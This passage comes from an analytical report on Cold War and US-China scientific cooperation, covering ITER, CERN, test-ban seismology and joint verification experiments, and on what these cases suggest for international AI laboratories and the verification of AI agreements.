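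According to papers in Matlock's files, Washington had kept the framework of the science agreements so that it could expand the work "if the political situation should warrant". In the same papers, reviving exchanges is described as a way to signal that the administration was serious about dialogue. Soviet officials also often insisted that political progress come first. In the early 1960s they said that disarmament had to precede cooperation in space, and in the mid-1980s they called Reagan's missile defence programme a serious obstacle to any major joint project.

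### A science agreement without AI

The United States and China also established diplomatic relations before agreeing to cooperate on science. Relations began on 1 January 1979, and later that month Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement covering farming, health, energy, space and the environment, among other fields. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits the agreement with major advances in health and environmental technology, and with encouraging universities and laboratories to cooperate outside government programmes. The agreement survived the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

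By 2023 the US government was much more worried about helping a technological rival. Han and Razdan report in the South China Morning Post that the Biden administration extended the agreement for six months in August 2023 and again in February 2024. It then lapsed until 13 December 2024, when the two governments signed a five-year renewal, backdated to August, that covers only basic research. Energy Daily describes new provisions on data reciprocity and settling disputes, and an exit clause in case one side doesn't comply.

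The renewed agreement covers work on the climate, oceans and geology, as well as the collection of influenza and air-quality data. Beijing Review reports that it excludes AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes a State Department statement that the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies".

This complicates proposals to start with harmless uses of AI. The two weather services can exchange observations under the agreement, but jointly training an AI model on those observations would probably be excluded. American officials ruled out AI as a whole, apparently with no exception for low-risk uses such as weather forecasting. They were similarly cautious about computers in the 1970s, but still allowed some joint projects.

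### Disease surveillance before and during Covid-19

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helped China train epidemiologists and monitor influenza. This work seemed to help in 2013, when a new bird flu, H7N9, began killing people in China. Chinese scientists published its genetic sequences as soon as they announced the first cases, and the CDC had a sample of the virus within two weeks.

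This cooperation weakened before the pandemic. The New York Times reported in August 2018 that China had withheld newer H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year. The Trump administration was also reducing the American presence in China. According to Reuters, the CDC's staff there fell from about 47 to 14 in the years before Covid-19, and the US government cut the post of an American epidemiologist who trained Chinese field investigators.

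Some personal contacts between scientists still worked, but the scientists could not overrule their governments. The heads of the American and Chinese disease control agencies spoke in the first days of January 2020, but China did not accept an American offer to send experts. Two Americans went in February with a WHO mission. A laboratory in Shanghai released the first genome of the virus on 11 January, through an Australian colleague, and the Chinese authorities closed the laboratory the next day for "rectification".

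Earlier joint work even became a source of suspicion. American health agencies had funded research on bat coronaviruses that included the Wuhan Institute of Virology and was meant to give early warning of outbreaks. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended the grant in April 2020, as American politicians asked whether the pandemic had started at the institute and the project became part of the dispute over who was to blame.

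### Climate talks as leverage

American officials hoped to keep climate cooperation separate from other disputes. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, rejected this in September 2021, when he told the American climate envoy John Kerry that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too.

China suspended its climate talks with the United States on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It also suspended cooperation on drugs, crime and illegal migration, and cancelled three sets of military talks. Suspending the climate talks let China show anger with little harm to itself, since it could go on building solar panels and cutting pollution at home. The US government wanted the talks, so China could use them as leverage.

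Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks in November 2022, and a year later the two governments announced a working group on climate action. Again, the leaders had to decide before cooperation could restart. The second Trump administration then abandoned this cooperation in 2025 along with the rest of its predecessor's climate policy. This had little to do with a crisis between the two countries, which shows that a change of government can endanger a joint programme as much as a dispute can.

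### How much research is lost

*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, compares groups more and less exposed to political tension between the United States and China to estimate its damage to science. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who attended became 4 per cent less likely to stay in the country. Chinese scientists also cited American work less, with no similar decline in the other direction. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 per cent.

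In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied the NIH's investigations into foreign influence, which began in 2018, by following more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. Scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with partners elsewhere, especially when the measure of productivity included the influence of their papers. The drop was larger in fields where joint work with China had been more common.

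These studies provide better evidence of cause and effect than most of the historical cases because they compare similar scientists before and after relations worsened. They measure the effect of politics on science but don't test the reverse. The effects they found are much smaller than the cuts of the early 1980s. Co-authorship among thousands of scientists is harder to stop because it doesn't depend on a single agreement, but most of those scientists have no connection to anyone who negotiates security agreements.

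### Did any of this protect a security negotiation?

All eleven American-Soviet science agreements were in force when Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never ratified the treaty. His administration also cut the joint programmes in response to the invasion, which suggests that seven years of broad cooperation had not given both countries a strong interest in good relations. Both governments kept observing most of the treaty's limits for several years, but they had military reasons to do so.

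Arms control could also proceed without much joint science. Talks on intermediate-range missiles opened in 1981 and talks on long-range weapons in 1982, while scientific exchanges were collapsing. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks in late 1983 because NATO had begun deploying new missiles in Europe, and it returned to negotiations before the exchanges had recovered.

The record with China is similar. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Beijing suspended arms control consultations, even though the science agreement remained in force. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, while the new climate working group continued to meet. There is no clear case in which a health, farming, space or climate programme kept a security negotiation going through a crisis, though relations might have been even worse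 without the joint work.

When the American academy of sciences suspended its workshops with the Soviet academy over the treatment of Sakharov, it exempted a new dialogue on arms control because it considered the subject too important to interrupt. The two academies held their first full meeting on arms control in January 1982, when relations between their governments were close to their worst.

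## What did ITER and other joint laboratories do for relations between rivals?

Governments could wind down most of the joint programmes of the 1970s by cutting travel money or letting an agreement lapse, but a machine that several countries are building together is harder to leave. The best-known example is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Fusion joins hydrogen nuclei to make helium, which releases energy. ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which strong magnets confine the hot fuel, and its goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. ITER's *History* dates the project to the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Mikhail Gorbachev proposed it to Ronald Reagan.

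Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, two years after they endorsed the joint fusion work that became ITER. The timing alone does not show that the reactor project helped bring about the treaty.

### How fusion reached the summit

Soviet and Western fusion scientists had shared results since the late 1950s, and Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev made the American-Soviet exchanges more formal in 1973. An international group later began planning a joint reactor called INTOR. Its members met in Vienna a few times a year but, according to ITER's anniversary article, never produced a real design. Relations cooled after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Western governments discussed fusion among themselves.

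Evgeny Velikhov, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, had known Gorbachev since their student days. In an interview, *Evgeny Velikhov* (Petrov, 2015), he recalled describing his idea for a new joint reactor to an American colleague, Michael Roberts, in Vienna. Roberts was sure nothing would come of it. Gorbachev took the idea to President Mitterrand in Paris, and on 25 October 1985 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed it to the American secretary of state, George Shultz. *Proposed US-USSR Prototype Magnetic Fusion Reactor* (Casey and Nall, 1985), a CIA note, recorded the proposal ten days later.

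The Defense Department opposed the plan. ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna* recounts that Charles Newstead, a physicist at the State Department, remembered "shouting matches" in the White House Situation Room with officials who feared giving the Soviets the secrets of Reagan's missile defence programme. The White House answered this fear publicly on the day of the summit statement with a fact sheet, *Magnetic Fusion Research* (White House, 1985). It pointed out that scientists in many countries already understood the basics, and promised that Western export controls would keep militarily useful technology out of the project. The United States could therefore agree without trusting the Soviet Union much.

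Fusion was the last item in the Geneva summit statement. William Martin, who had worked for Reagan's National Security Council, later called it "the only tangible product agreed upon" there. That slightly overstates the case, since the two governments also signed a cultural agreement, but the summit produced few concrete results, and fusion gave the leaders something to announce.

### A by-product of the thaw

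Negotiations that included intermediate-range missiles began seven months before Shevardnadze's proposal, on 12 March 1985, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Reagan's acting science adviser, John McTague, told Congress in May 1986 that scientific cooperation with the Soviets could never be separated from political tension. His testimony, now in the Reagan Library's *ICCUSA* folder, also said that relations had begun to change in the 18 months before Geneva, partly because of the arms negotiations. On his account, arms control helped make the fusion project possible.

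A dispute over missile defence was the main obstacle to the missile treaty, because Moscow had insisted on settling intermediate-range missiles, long-range missiles and missile defence together. At a Politburo meeting on 26 February 1987, Gorbachev complained that the arms talks were reaching a dead end, and Andrei Gromyko suggested separating the SS-20, the main Soviet intermediate-range missile, from the other issues (National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*). The Soviet leaders did so, and later agreed to give up their new SS-23 missiles too. NATO's foreign ministers approved the plan that summer, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December.

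ITER hardly existed at that point. The Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and the European atomic energy community had chosen its name in March 1987, but they did not endorse starting conceptual design work until April 1988, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard). In February 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *A Star Is Waiting to Be Born* suggested that improving relations might speed up the reactor's development.

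In June 1986 Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, reported to Shultz on several meetings in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*. He doubted that the United States wanted to give the Soviets an unlimited right to observe its laboratories, which a draft offer on missile defence might have allowed. He also passed on the physicist Edward Teller's opinion that a pure fusion reactor would fail because making it safe would cost too much. Nitze did not connect fusion with laboratory access, and the leaders' endorsement of joint fusion research seven months earlier evidently hadn't made him more relaxed about Soviet observers.

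There is some evidence on the other side. Jack Matlock supported the fusion plan while working on arms control for Reagan, and Velikhov also took part in the joint seismic experiments of the 1980s, which dealt directly with nuclear tests. Roberts, who led the American fusion delegation, told Degitz (*Michael Roberts*, 2015) that years of annual meetings had earned him a reputation as an honest broker. His Soviet counterpart's usual attitude was "if it is okay with you, it is okay with me". Roberts had also heard that Reagan liked the idea of American and Soviet engineers living and working together.

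The trust was real and probably made the reactor easier to negotiate, but it was between fusion managers and about fusion, where both sides wanted the same result. ITER looks much more like a by-product of the thaw than a cause of the treaty.

### Paying in magnets

The European Union pays for about half of ITER, and each of the other six members pays 9.1 per cent. Members contribute mostly by making parts at home and shipping them to France. This lets each government spend most of the money on its own industry and gives its engineers practice in building a reactor. Members also share the project's knowledge, so a country that pays about a tenth of the cost can use all of that knowledge for fusion research.

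ITER's founding treaty, in force since 2007, makes leaving expensive. Any member except the European Union, which hosts the reactor, may withdraw after ten years, but it still owes its full share of the construction cost. The United States left much more easily in the late 1990s, when ITER was only a design and no such treaty existed, and rejoined in 2003.

McTague told Congress that joint projects chosen mainly for diplomatic reasons, with little scientific value, tended to lose support. ITER avoided this problem because fusion researchers in all the member countries wanted the machine, which was too expensive for most of those countries to build alone.

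But building it this way has been slow and costly. In 2010 the estimated cost was about €15 billion, and the project planned to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2016. That date moved to 2019, then 2020, then 2025 (Physics World's timeline). In 2024 the project dropped this early test in favor of starting research in 2034 with a more complete machine, at an extra cost of €5 billion (Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*). The machine should reach full magnetic energy in 2036 and begin operating in 2039 with deuterium and tritium, the fuel that would produce large amounts of power. European auditors put the EU's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, up €4.2 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*).

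Work has gone better since then. Barabaschi (2026), the project's director-general, reported in January in *ITER* that the project had completed 3 per cent more work than scheduled and spent less on it than planned. On 25–26 November 2026 engineers lowered the seventh of the reactor's nine main sections into place, and the last two should follow by mid-2027 (Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*).

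It is hard to say how much of the delay comes from having members supply parts, because weak management, the pandemic and the difficulty of building a first-of-its-kind reactor also contributed. Still, six members set up production of superconducting cable for the same set of magnets because each wanted the know-how, which a single buyer would hardly have done. Factories on different continents also made parts that had to fit together almost perfectly, and some needed long repairs. Supplying parts gave every member a stake in the project, but it also meant that a problem in one country could hold up all the others.

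### Who stayed together after February 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine tested three joint projects at once.

Russia kept its place at ITER. Its largest single contribution, a ring-shaped magnet weighing about 200 tonnes, was due to leave for France in May 2022, but sanctions on Russian ships delayed it until November. Euronews (2022) reported that Leonid Khimchenko, a senior Russian scientist on the project, told the news agency AFP that the reactor would not work without the magnet. The magnet reached the site in February 2023, the same month Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

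The other members had little choice but to keep working with Russia. The White House announced in June 2022 that it would wind down research with Russian state institutions, but it lacked the authority to do so at ITER, as Ambrose reported for the American Physical Society. ITER's rules contain no way to expel a member, and EU sanctions exempt the project. In 2025 the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, told members of the European Parliament who wanted Russia out that it could not be excluded, according to a statement reproduced by Leave Russia, a site that tracks foreign organizations' ties with the country. Ukrainian critics object that the exemption helps Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026) argues that Russia has strengthened its role as a supplier of critical parts.

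Russia's cooperation with ITER has recently grown. In June 2026 ITER signed an agreement with Moscow's Kurchatov Institute on joint research and training doctoral students. A month later the Russian science minister, Valery Falkov, visited the site and called it "a unique space of trust" (ITER (2026)). But a government under sanctions has an interest in saying this, and Russia's partners could not have removed it from the project even if they had trusted it less.

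CERN, by contrast, chose not to renew its cooperation agreement with Russia, which came up for renewal every five years. Russia had worked with the laboratory for decades but was never a full member. CERN's member states announced this intention in June 2022, and the cooperation ended on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, an international body in which Russia is the dominant member. CERN lost money and expertise in the separation, but its accelerator could run without Russia.

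The American and Russian halves of the International Space Station could not separate as easily as the Apollo and Soyuz craft, which parted after two days. The halves have operated as one vehicle for more than two decades. Russian engines and cargo ships do much to keep the station in orbit, and American solar panels supply much of the Russian half's electricity. In July 2022 the head of the Russian space agency said Russia would leave after 2024. That same month his agency and NASA agreed to carry each other's crew members, and Russia later committed to staying until 2028.

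Cooperation with Russia continued at ITER, where leaving was difficult, and ended at CERN, where the agreement could be left to expire. Trust doesn't easily explain the difference, because Russian and Western physicists had a long history of friendly contact at both.

There is a stronger case that the space station helped with a security problem than that ITER did. When the Clinton administration invited Russia to join the project in 1993, it linked the invitation to limits on missile exports, and Russia agreed not to transfer rocket engine technology to India. The Russian space industry, which badly needed money, received about $400 million in American contracts. But Russia was exchanging one source of income for another, and the United States did not have to trust its intentions to make the deal.

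### No nuclear treaty left

The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 ended in August 2019, after the United States withdrew. New START expired in February 2026. President Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that would include China (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). In September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

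On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence from the 1985 Geneva statement, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they did not agree to negotiate any limits. A week later ITER installed its seventh section. The Geneva summit had encouraged both arms control and the reactor project, and only the reactor project is still going ahead.

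ITER may still have preserved useful contacts. But presidents who can meet in person already have a way to communicate. They disagree about whether to have limits and whether China should accept them too, and fusion scientists can do little to resolve either question.

### What a joint AI laboratory would reveal

Several proposals would copy these institutions for AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketched a joint safety project, modelled on ITER and CERN, that would give researchers from many countries access to advanced models and large amounts of computing power. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) went much further, proposing a single international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

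If members kept their own laboratories, they would learn from a joint one how skilled the others' researchers were, which dangers they took seriously and how carefully they worked. An American who had watched Chinese colleagues stop a risky experiment might be less inclined to assume that nobody in China cares about losing control of AI. But this would be evidence about those colleagues, not about a military laboratory they had never visited. Joint fusion research did not let the Americans count Soviet missiles, and the INF Treaty needed its own inspectors, with powers that National Security Archive (2019) describes as new to arms control.

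As with a shared weather model, a government that planned to cheat would still have good reasons to join a joint laboratory. Its partners might notice clues, such as the government sending mediocre researchers, suddenly recalling its best ones, or offering very little computing power after buying a large number of chips. But a government might also do these things because it was worried about spying or short of money.

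The ties that kept Russia in ITER would also be weaker in a joint AI laboratory. A departing country might take a copy of the model, whereas it couldn't take its magnet home from ITER, and its researchers would certainly take what they had learned. To prevent copying, the members could keep the model on guarded computers that worked only with the consent of several governments. They would then have to agree on access rules, security checks and ways of detecting theft, some of which a frontier safety agreement might reuse. ITER has something similar on a small scale, a working group on export control and peaceful uses that Roberts later chaired.

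Joining the exclusive laboratory would signal a state's commitment, because the state would have to give up its own frontier projects. But the other members would have to confirm that those projects had closed. They would need to know where the large clusters of AI chips were and what each was running, and neither ITER nor CERN has ever had to collect that kind of information about its members.

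## What happened when rivals worked together on the danger itself?

Negotiators who wanted to ban nuclear tests did have to collect that kind of information. A government that kept testing in secret could improve its weapons while its rivals kept their word, so from 1958 American and Soviet scientists worked, with long interruptions, on ways to detect hidden explosions. Unlike the work on polio vaccine or fusion, this work dealt with the danger the two governments were negotiating about, but it still went badly at first.

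### Geneva in 1958

By 1957 the two governments were stuck because the United States wanted a working control system before any agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out the monitoring so that a political agreement could follow. Khrushchev objected that experts couldn't solve a political problem, but he agreed in May 1958. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the American scientists to treat detection as a purely technical matter and to need no political guidance.

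The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August, with scientists from four Western and four communist countries. They agreed fairly easily that sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris would reveal tests in the air or the sea. Underground tests were much harder to detect because the debris stays buried and the only signal that travels far is a seismic wave like those from earthquakes. The scientists also had data from just one contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, about a ninth that of the Hiroshima bomb.

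*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the delegations agreed on a design for the monitoring network. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he expected to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted his proposal. They did not settle who would decide whether to inspect the site of an unexplained event. The West wanted every such event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a vote each time, with a veto.

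Treaty talks opened on 31 October 1958, with the experts' report as their technical basis, and the nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years. No weather or health project led so directly to a security negotiation. But the two governments had convened the experts for this purpose, so the political interest came first. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, Scoville presents the agreed conclusions as significant for intelligence too.

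### Same data, opposite conclusions

The United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958. In January 1959 its negotiators announced that, judging by the new data, the Geneva network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider this, but in November 1959 the Soviet Union sent scientists to a second technical meeting.

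The Americans and Soviets had a major dispute over how strongly an explosion of a given size shakes the ground. Seismologists express the shaking as a magnitude, M, on a logarithmic scale. For an explosion of Y kilotons, the Americans proposed M = 3.65 + log Y and the Soviets M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The two formulas give almost the same magnitude at 20 kilotons, 4.95 and 5.07, but at one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. This gap mattered a great deal because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The Americans calculated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton test. The final Soviet figure was 3,000.

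The Soviets had left out the smaller explosions and the readings from stations at middle distances, where the earth's structure weakens seismic waves. The Americans used every reading, and their statistician said most of his profession would look at anyone using the Soviet method "in a very peculiar way".

Then the Americans presented a theory that a bomb set off in a huge underground cavity would produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, defended the theory alongside Albert Latter, who opposed one. Bethe later recalled that the Russians seemed stunned, because the theory implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale.

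Barth found that every scientist's position at the 1959 meeting matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether to ban tests. The records contain no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments or that the Americans had orders to stress disagreement. The data were uncertain enough for each side to reach the conclusion that suited its government.

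Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew that the real number was about zero. Expert work on the danger had therefore made a full ban look harder to monitor than it was.

### Pugwash and a treaty without inspectors

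The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought scientists from both blocs together unofficially to discuss nuclear weapons. At the 1962 conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed automatic seismic stations inside the nuclear powers' territory. These "black boxes" would reduce the need for foreign staff, whom Moscow suspected of spying.

After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the Soviet government took up the idea. It proposed three sites and offered to let international personnel help install the equipment. The Americans thought seven stations might be enough. They also wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev would allow only two or three. Pugwash had given the negotiators a new option, but neither government accepted the other's numbers.

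In July 1963 the American delegation to the final nuclear test-ban talks in Moscow included one seismologist, Frank Press. The delegation tried to arrange meetings for him with Soviet colleagues, but the hosts said they were all away or unavailable. A few days later the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

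This partial ban has no verification clause, because each side relied on its own instruments. It bans tests in the air and the sea, which the experts had found easy to detect in 1958, but not underground tests, which they had argued about. The experts' work thus helped determine what the treaty could cover. Barth gives the Cuban crisis much of the credit for making the governments willing to sign, as do Richards and Zavales. Public alarm about fallout added to the pressure. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

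Meanwhile, the dispute led the US Defense Department to increase government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold. Part of the money paid for a worldwide network of standard seismographs that any earthquake researcher could use. According to *seismograph diplomacy* (2020), Eastern Bloc organizations declined an invitation to take part, and China stayed out too. The Soviet Union did not join this more harmless project even though its scientists had gone to Geneva to argue about bombs.

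### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate didn't ratify it for 16 years, and American officials accused the Soviets of "likely" violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) attributes the accusations to a misuse of seismic measurements. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, but the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan doesn't, so the same bomb looks bigger there. An 80-kiloton American test in Alaska had shown the problem in 1965, when the formula used for Nevada tests put it at 300 kilotons. After correction for the rock, the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

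The treaty provided for exchanging data that would have helped with this correction, but only after ratification. Senators were reluctant to ratify the treaty because they doubted the measurements.

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Ronald Reagan declined. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is a first-hand account of what happened next. Evgeny Velikhov, the fusion physicist who had proposed the joint reactor, told Frank von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen that private groups should set up their own laboratory to detect tests. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had a similar idea and presented it in Moscow in May 1986. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend.

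American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986 and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. They chose instruments that record high frequencies, which make explosions easier to tell from earthquakes, and put the permanent ones in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from noise at the surface. They and their Soviet colleagues also used chemical explosions to measure how well the rock carried seismic waves, the kind of information the ratification dispute had lacked.

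The stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record at first, because the Soviet Union had suspended testing. But allowing the stations was a credible signal, because they could have exposed a secret Soviet test. In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton if the Soviets did the same. The Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992. The resulting law, enacted that October, also required negotiations on a full ban, which produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

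The participants say Soviet openness had a dramatic effect on the House. They were there, but they have an obvious interest in the story, and Gorbachev's moratorium may have influenced Congress as much as the instruments did. The Senate agreed only after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

Later work by the same circle had more tangible results. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, an American physicist who knew the uranium market, suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that uranium from surplus warheads could become fuel for power stations. Over the next two decades, the United States and Russia turned 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, into reactor fuel.

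Some of the people involved came from benign science. Velikhov had made many Western contacts through fusion, and the seismologists came from an oceanographic institution in California and a Soviet institute for the physics of the earth. But von Hippel and colleagues write that Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, a Soviet space scientist, had benefited from earlier dialogues on nuclear arms control with senior American physicists. One of the American participants was Wolfgang Panofsky, who had been a US delegate to the quarrelsome meeting of 1959. Those years of talks about weapons seem to have helped prepare for this work more than the contacts made through fusion.

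### Two explosions measured by both sides

Official efforts to improve measurements went on at the same time. In 1986 the Reagan administration invited Soviet scientists to examine an American method called CORRTEX, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Engineers lower a cable into the ground near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes it progressively. They calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. This avoids the uncertainty about distant rock, but it requires letting foreigners work beside a nuclear test.

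In 1987 the two governments sent senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they decided to settle the argument with an experiment. Each country would explode a bomb at its own test site, and both sides would measure both yields on site. The Nevada test took place in August 1988 and the Semipalatinsk test on 14 September. The White House said that day that the results should allow Moscow to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library (1988)).

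Negotiators then finished the new verification rules. The Senate approved the threshold treaty unanimously in September 1990, and ratification followed on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment. Of the cases so far, this one shows the clearest link between joint technical work and a security agreement, because weapons specialists who were already advising the negotiators designed the experiment to resolve a particular dispute.

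But ratification changed little. Both countries said they had been observing the limit for 14 years, and the Bush administration ruled out further restrictions until it had gained experience with the new rules. Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification had never been the main obstacle. In their view, the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing, and doubts about seismology gave them a respectable reason for delay. An experiment can settle technical doubts like these without changing a government's wish to keep testing.

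The scientists of 1988 succeeded where those of 1959 had failed partly because both sides measured the same explosions. The 1959 scientists had argued over readings that one side had collected from its own explosions with its own instruments. Better politics also helped, since Reagan and Gorbachev had signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles about eight months before the first joint test.

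AI verification could run into the same problem as the 1959 talks. If inspectors estimated a data centre's computation from its electricity use, each government's engineers could choose assumptions that made their own side look innocent. A joint experiment might help. Each country would run an agreed training job of known size, and both would try to measure it with the proposed equipment before relying on that equipment in a treaty.

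### Locks for other people's bombs

In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of its nuclear weapon locks, called permissive action links, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries were safer if neither could start a war by accident, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

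RAND attributes part of the success to earlier engagement between "subject matter experts", which suggests people who knew about nuclear weapons and their control. American and Soviet specialists had met at Geneva and at Pugwash by the early 1960s. A later programme also suggests that earlier contact between such experts helps. From 1994 American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on warhead security, and Americans who knew their counterparts from earlier joint projects could warn them about approaches that would not work without disclosing their own designs.

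Chinese scientists asked the Americans for help with older types of lock in the early 1990s but did not get it. The Americans were unsure how much they could explain without giving away weapons secrets, and the two sides had little shared experience to guide them. The United States and China had by then cooperated on civilian science for more than ten years, but that evidently wasn't enough to make this help possible.

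Another obstacle, besides lack of contact, was that American officials feared Pakistan would keep safer weapons at higher readiness and so increase the overall danger. RAND sees a similar risk with AI, since a government may give a more controllable model a larger role in its armed forces.

### Chinese physicists and American weapons laboratories

The best case for harmless science as a first step comes from physics. Pan's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* begins in November 1972, when Panofsky, by then director of a particle physics laboratory at Stanford, received Zhang Wenyu, the head of Beijing's Institute of Atomic Energy, who wanted help with particle physics. Chinese scientists became regular visitors to American national laboratories, and Panofsky advised on China's first large accelerator. He later took part in unofficial nuclear talks with China.

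These civilian exchanges led to contacts between weapons scientists. In 1979 the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory met the deputy head of China's nuclear weapons programme, who was travelling with a delegation from the Chinese Nuclear Society. Yang Fujia, a physicist who had visited Los Alamos in 1978, later arranged for American laboratory and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. What they learned about the test tunnels helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese bombs more precisely.

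The same people did move from peaceful science to sensitive security contacts, as advocates of the step-by-step approach hope. But particle physics was closer to weapons work than most peaceful science. Zhang's institute had supplied research and material for the Chinese bomb, and a delegation of nuclear physicists, unlike one of crop scientists, was likely to include people who knew the weapons programme. Washington also made nuclear trade conditional on Chinese promises not to spread weapons, so personal contacts were not the only influence on Beijing.

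Some AI applications may resemble physics more than farming in this respect. Google DeepMind and Huawei, for example, have each built weather models and large language models. A joint weather project staffed by such companies could introduce people who matter for frontier AI to each other, but it would also risk exposing the companies' most valuable knowledge to a rival.

The laboratories began a formal exchange programme in 1994. American scientists offered advice on guarding and accounting for nuclear material and on monitoring arms control agreements. The two sides compiled a glossary and built a model storage facility in Beijing with American cameras, locks and detectors. The programme was small, requiring roughly the work of two full-time staff on the American side. The Americans also proposed a joint seismic experiment, but a Chinese institute declined because the results might reveal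 the yields of past Chinese tests.

The cooperation ended in 1999, after a committee of the US House of Representatives under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing nuclear secrets, partly through contacts with the laboratories. Michael May, a former director of one of the laboratories, and other specialists disputed much of the committee's report, but by then it was politically impossible to continue. Work on the danger itself was no safer from a political crisis than the health and climate programmes. It may even have been easier to attack, since critics could say that weapons scientists were meeting the enemy.

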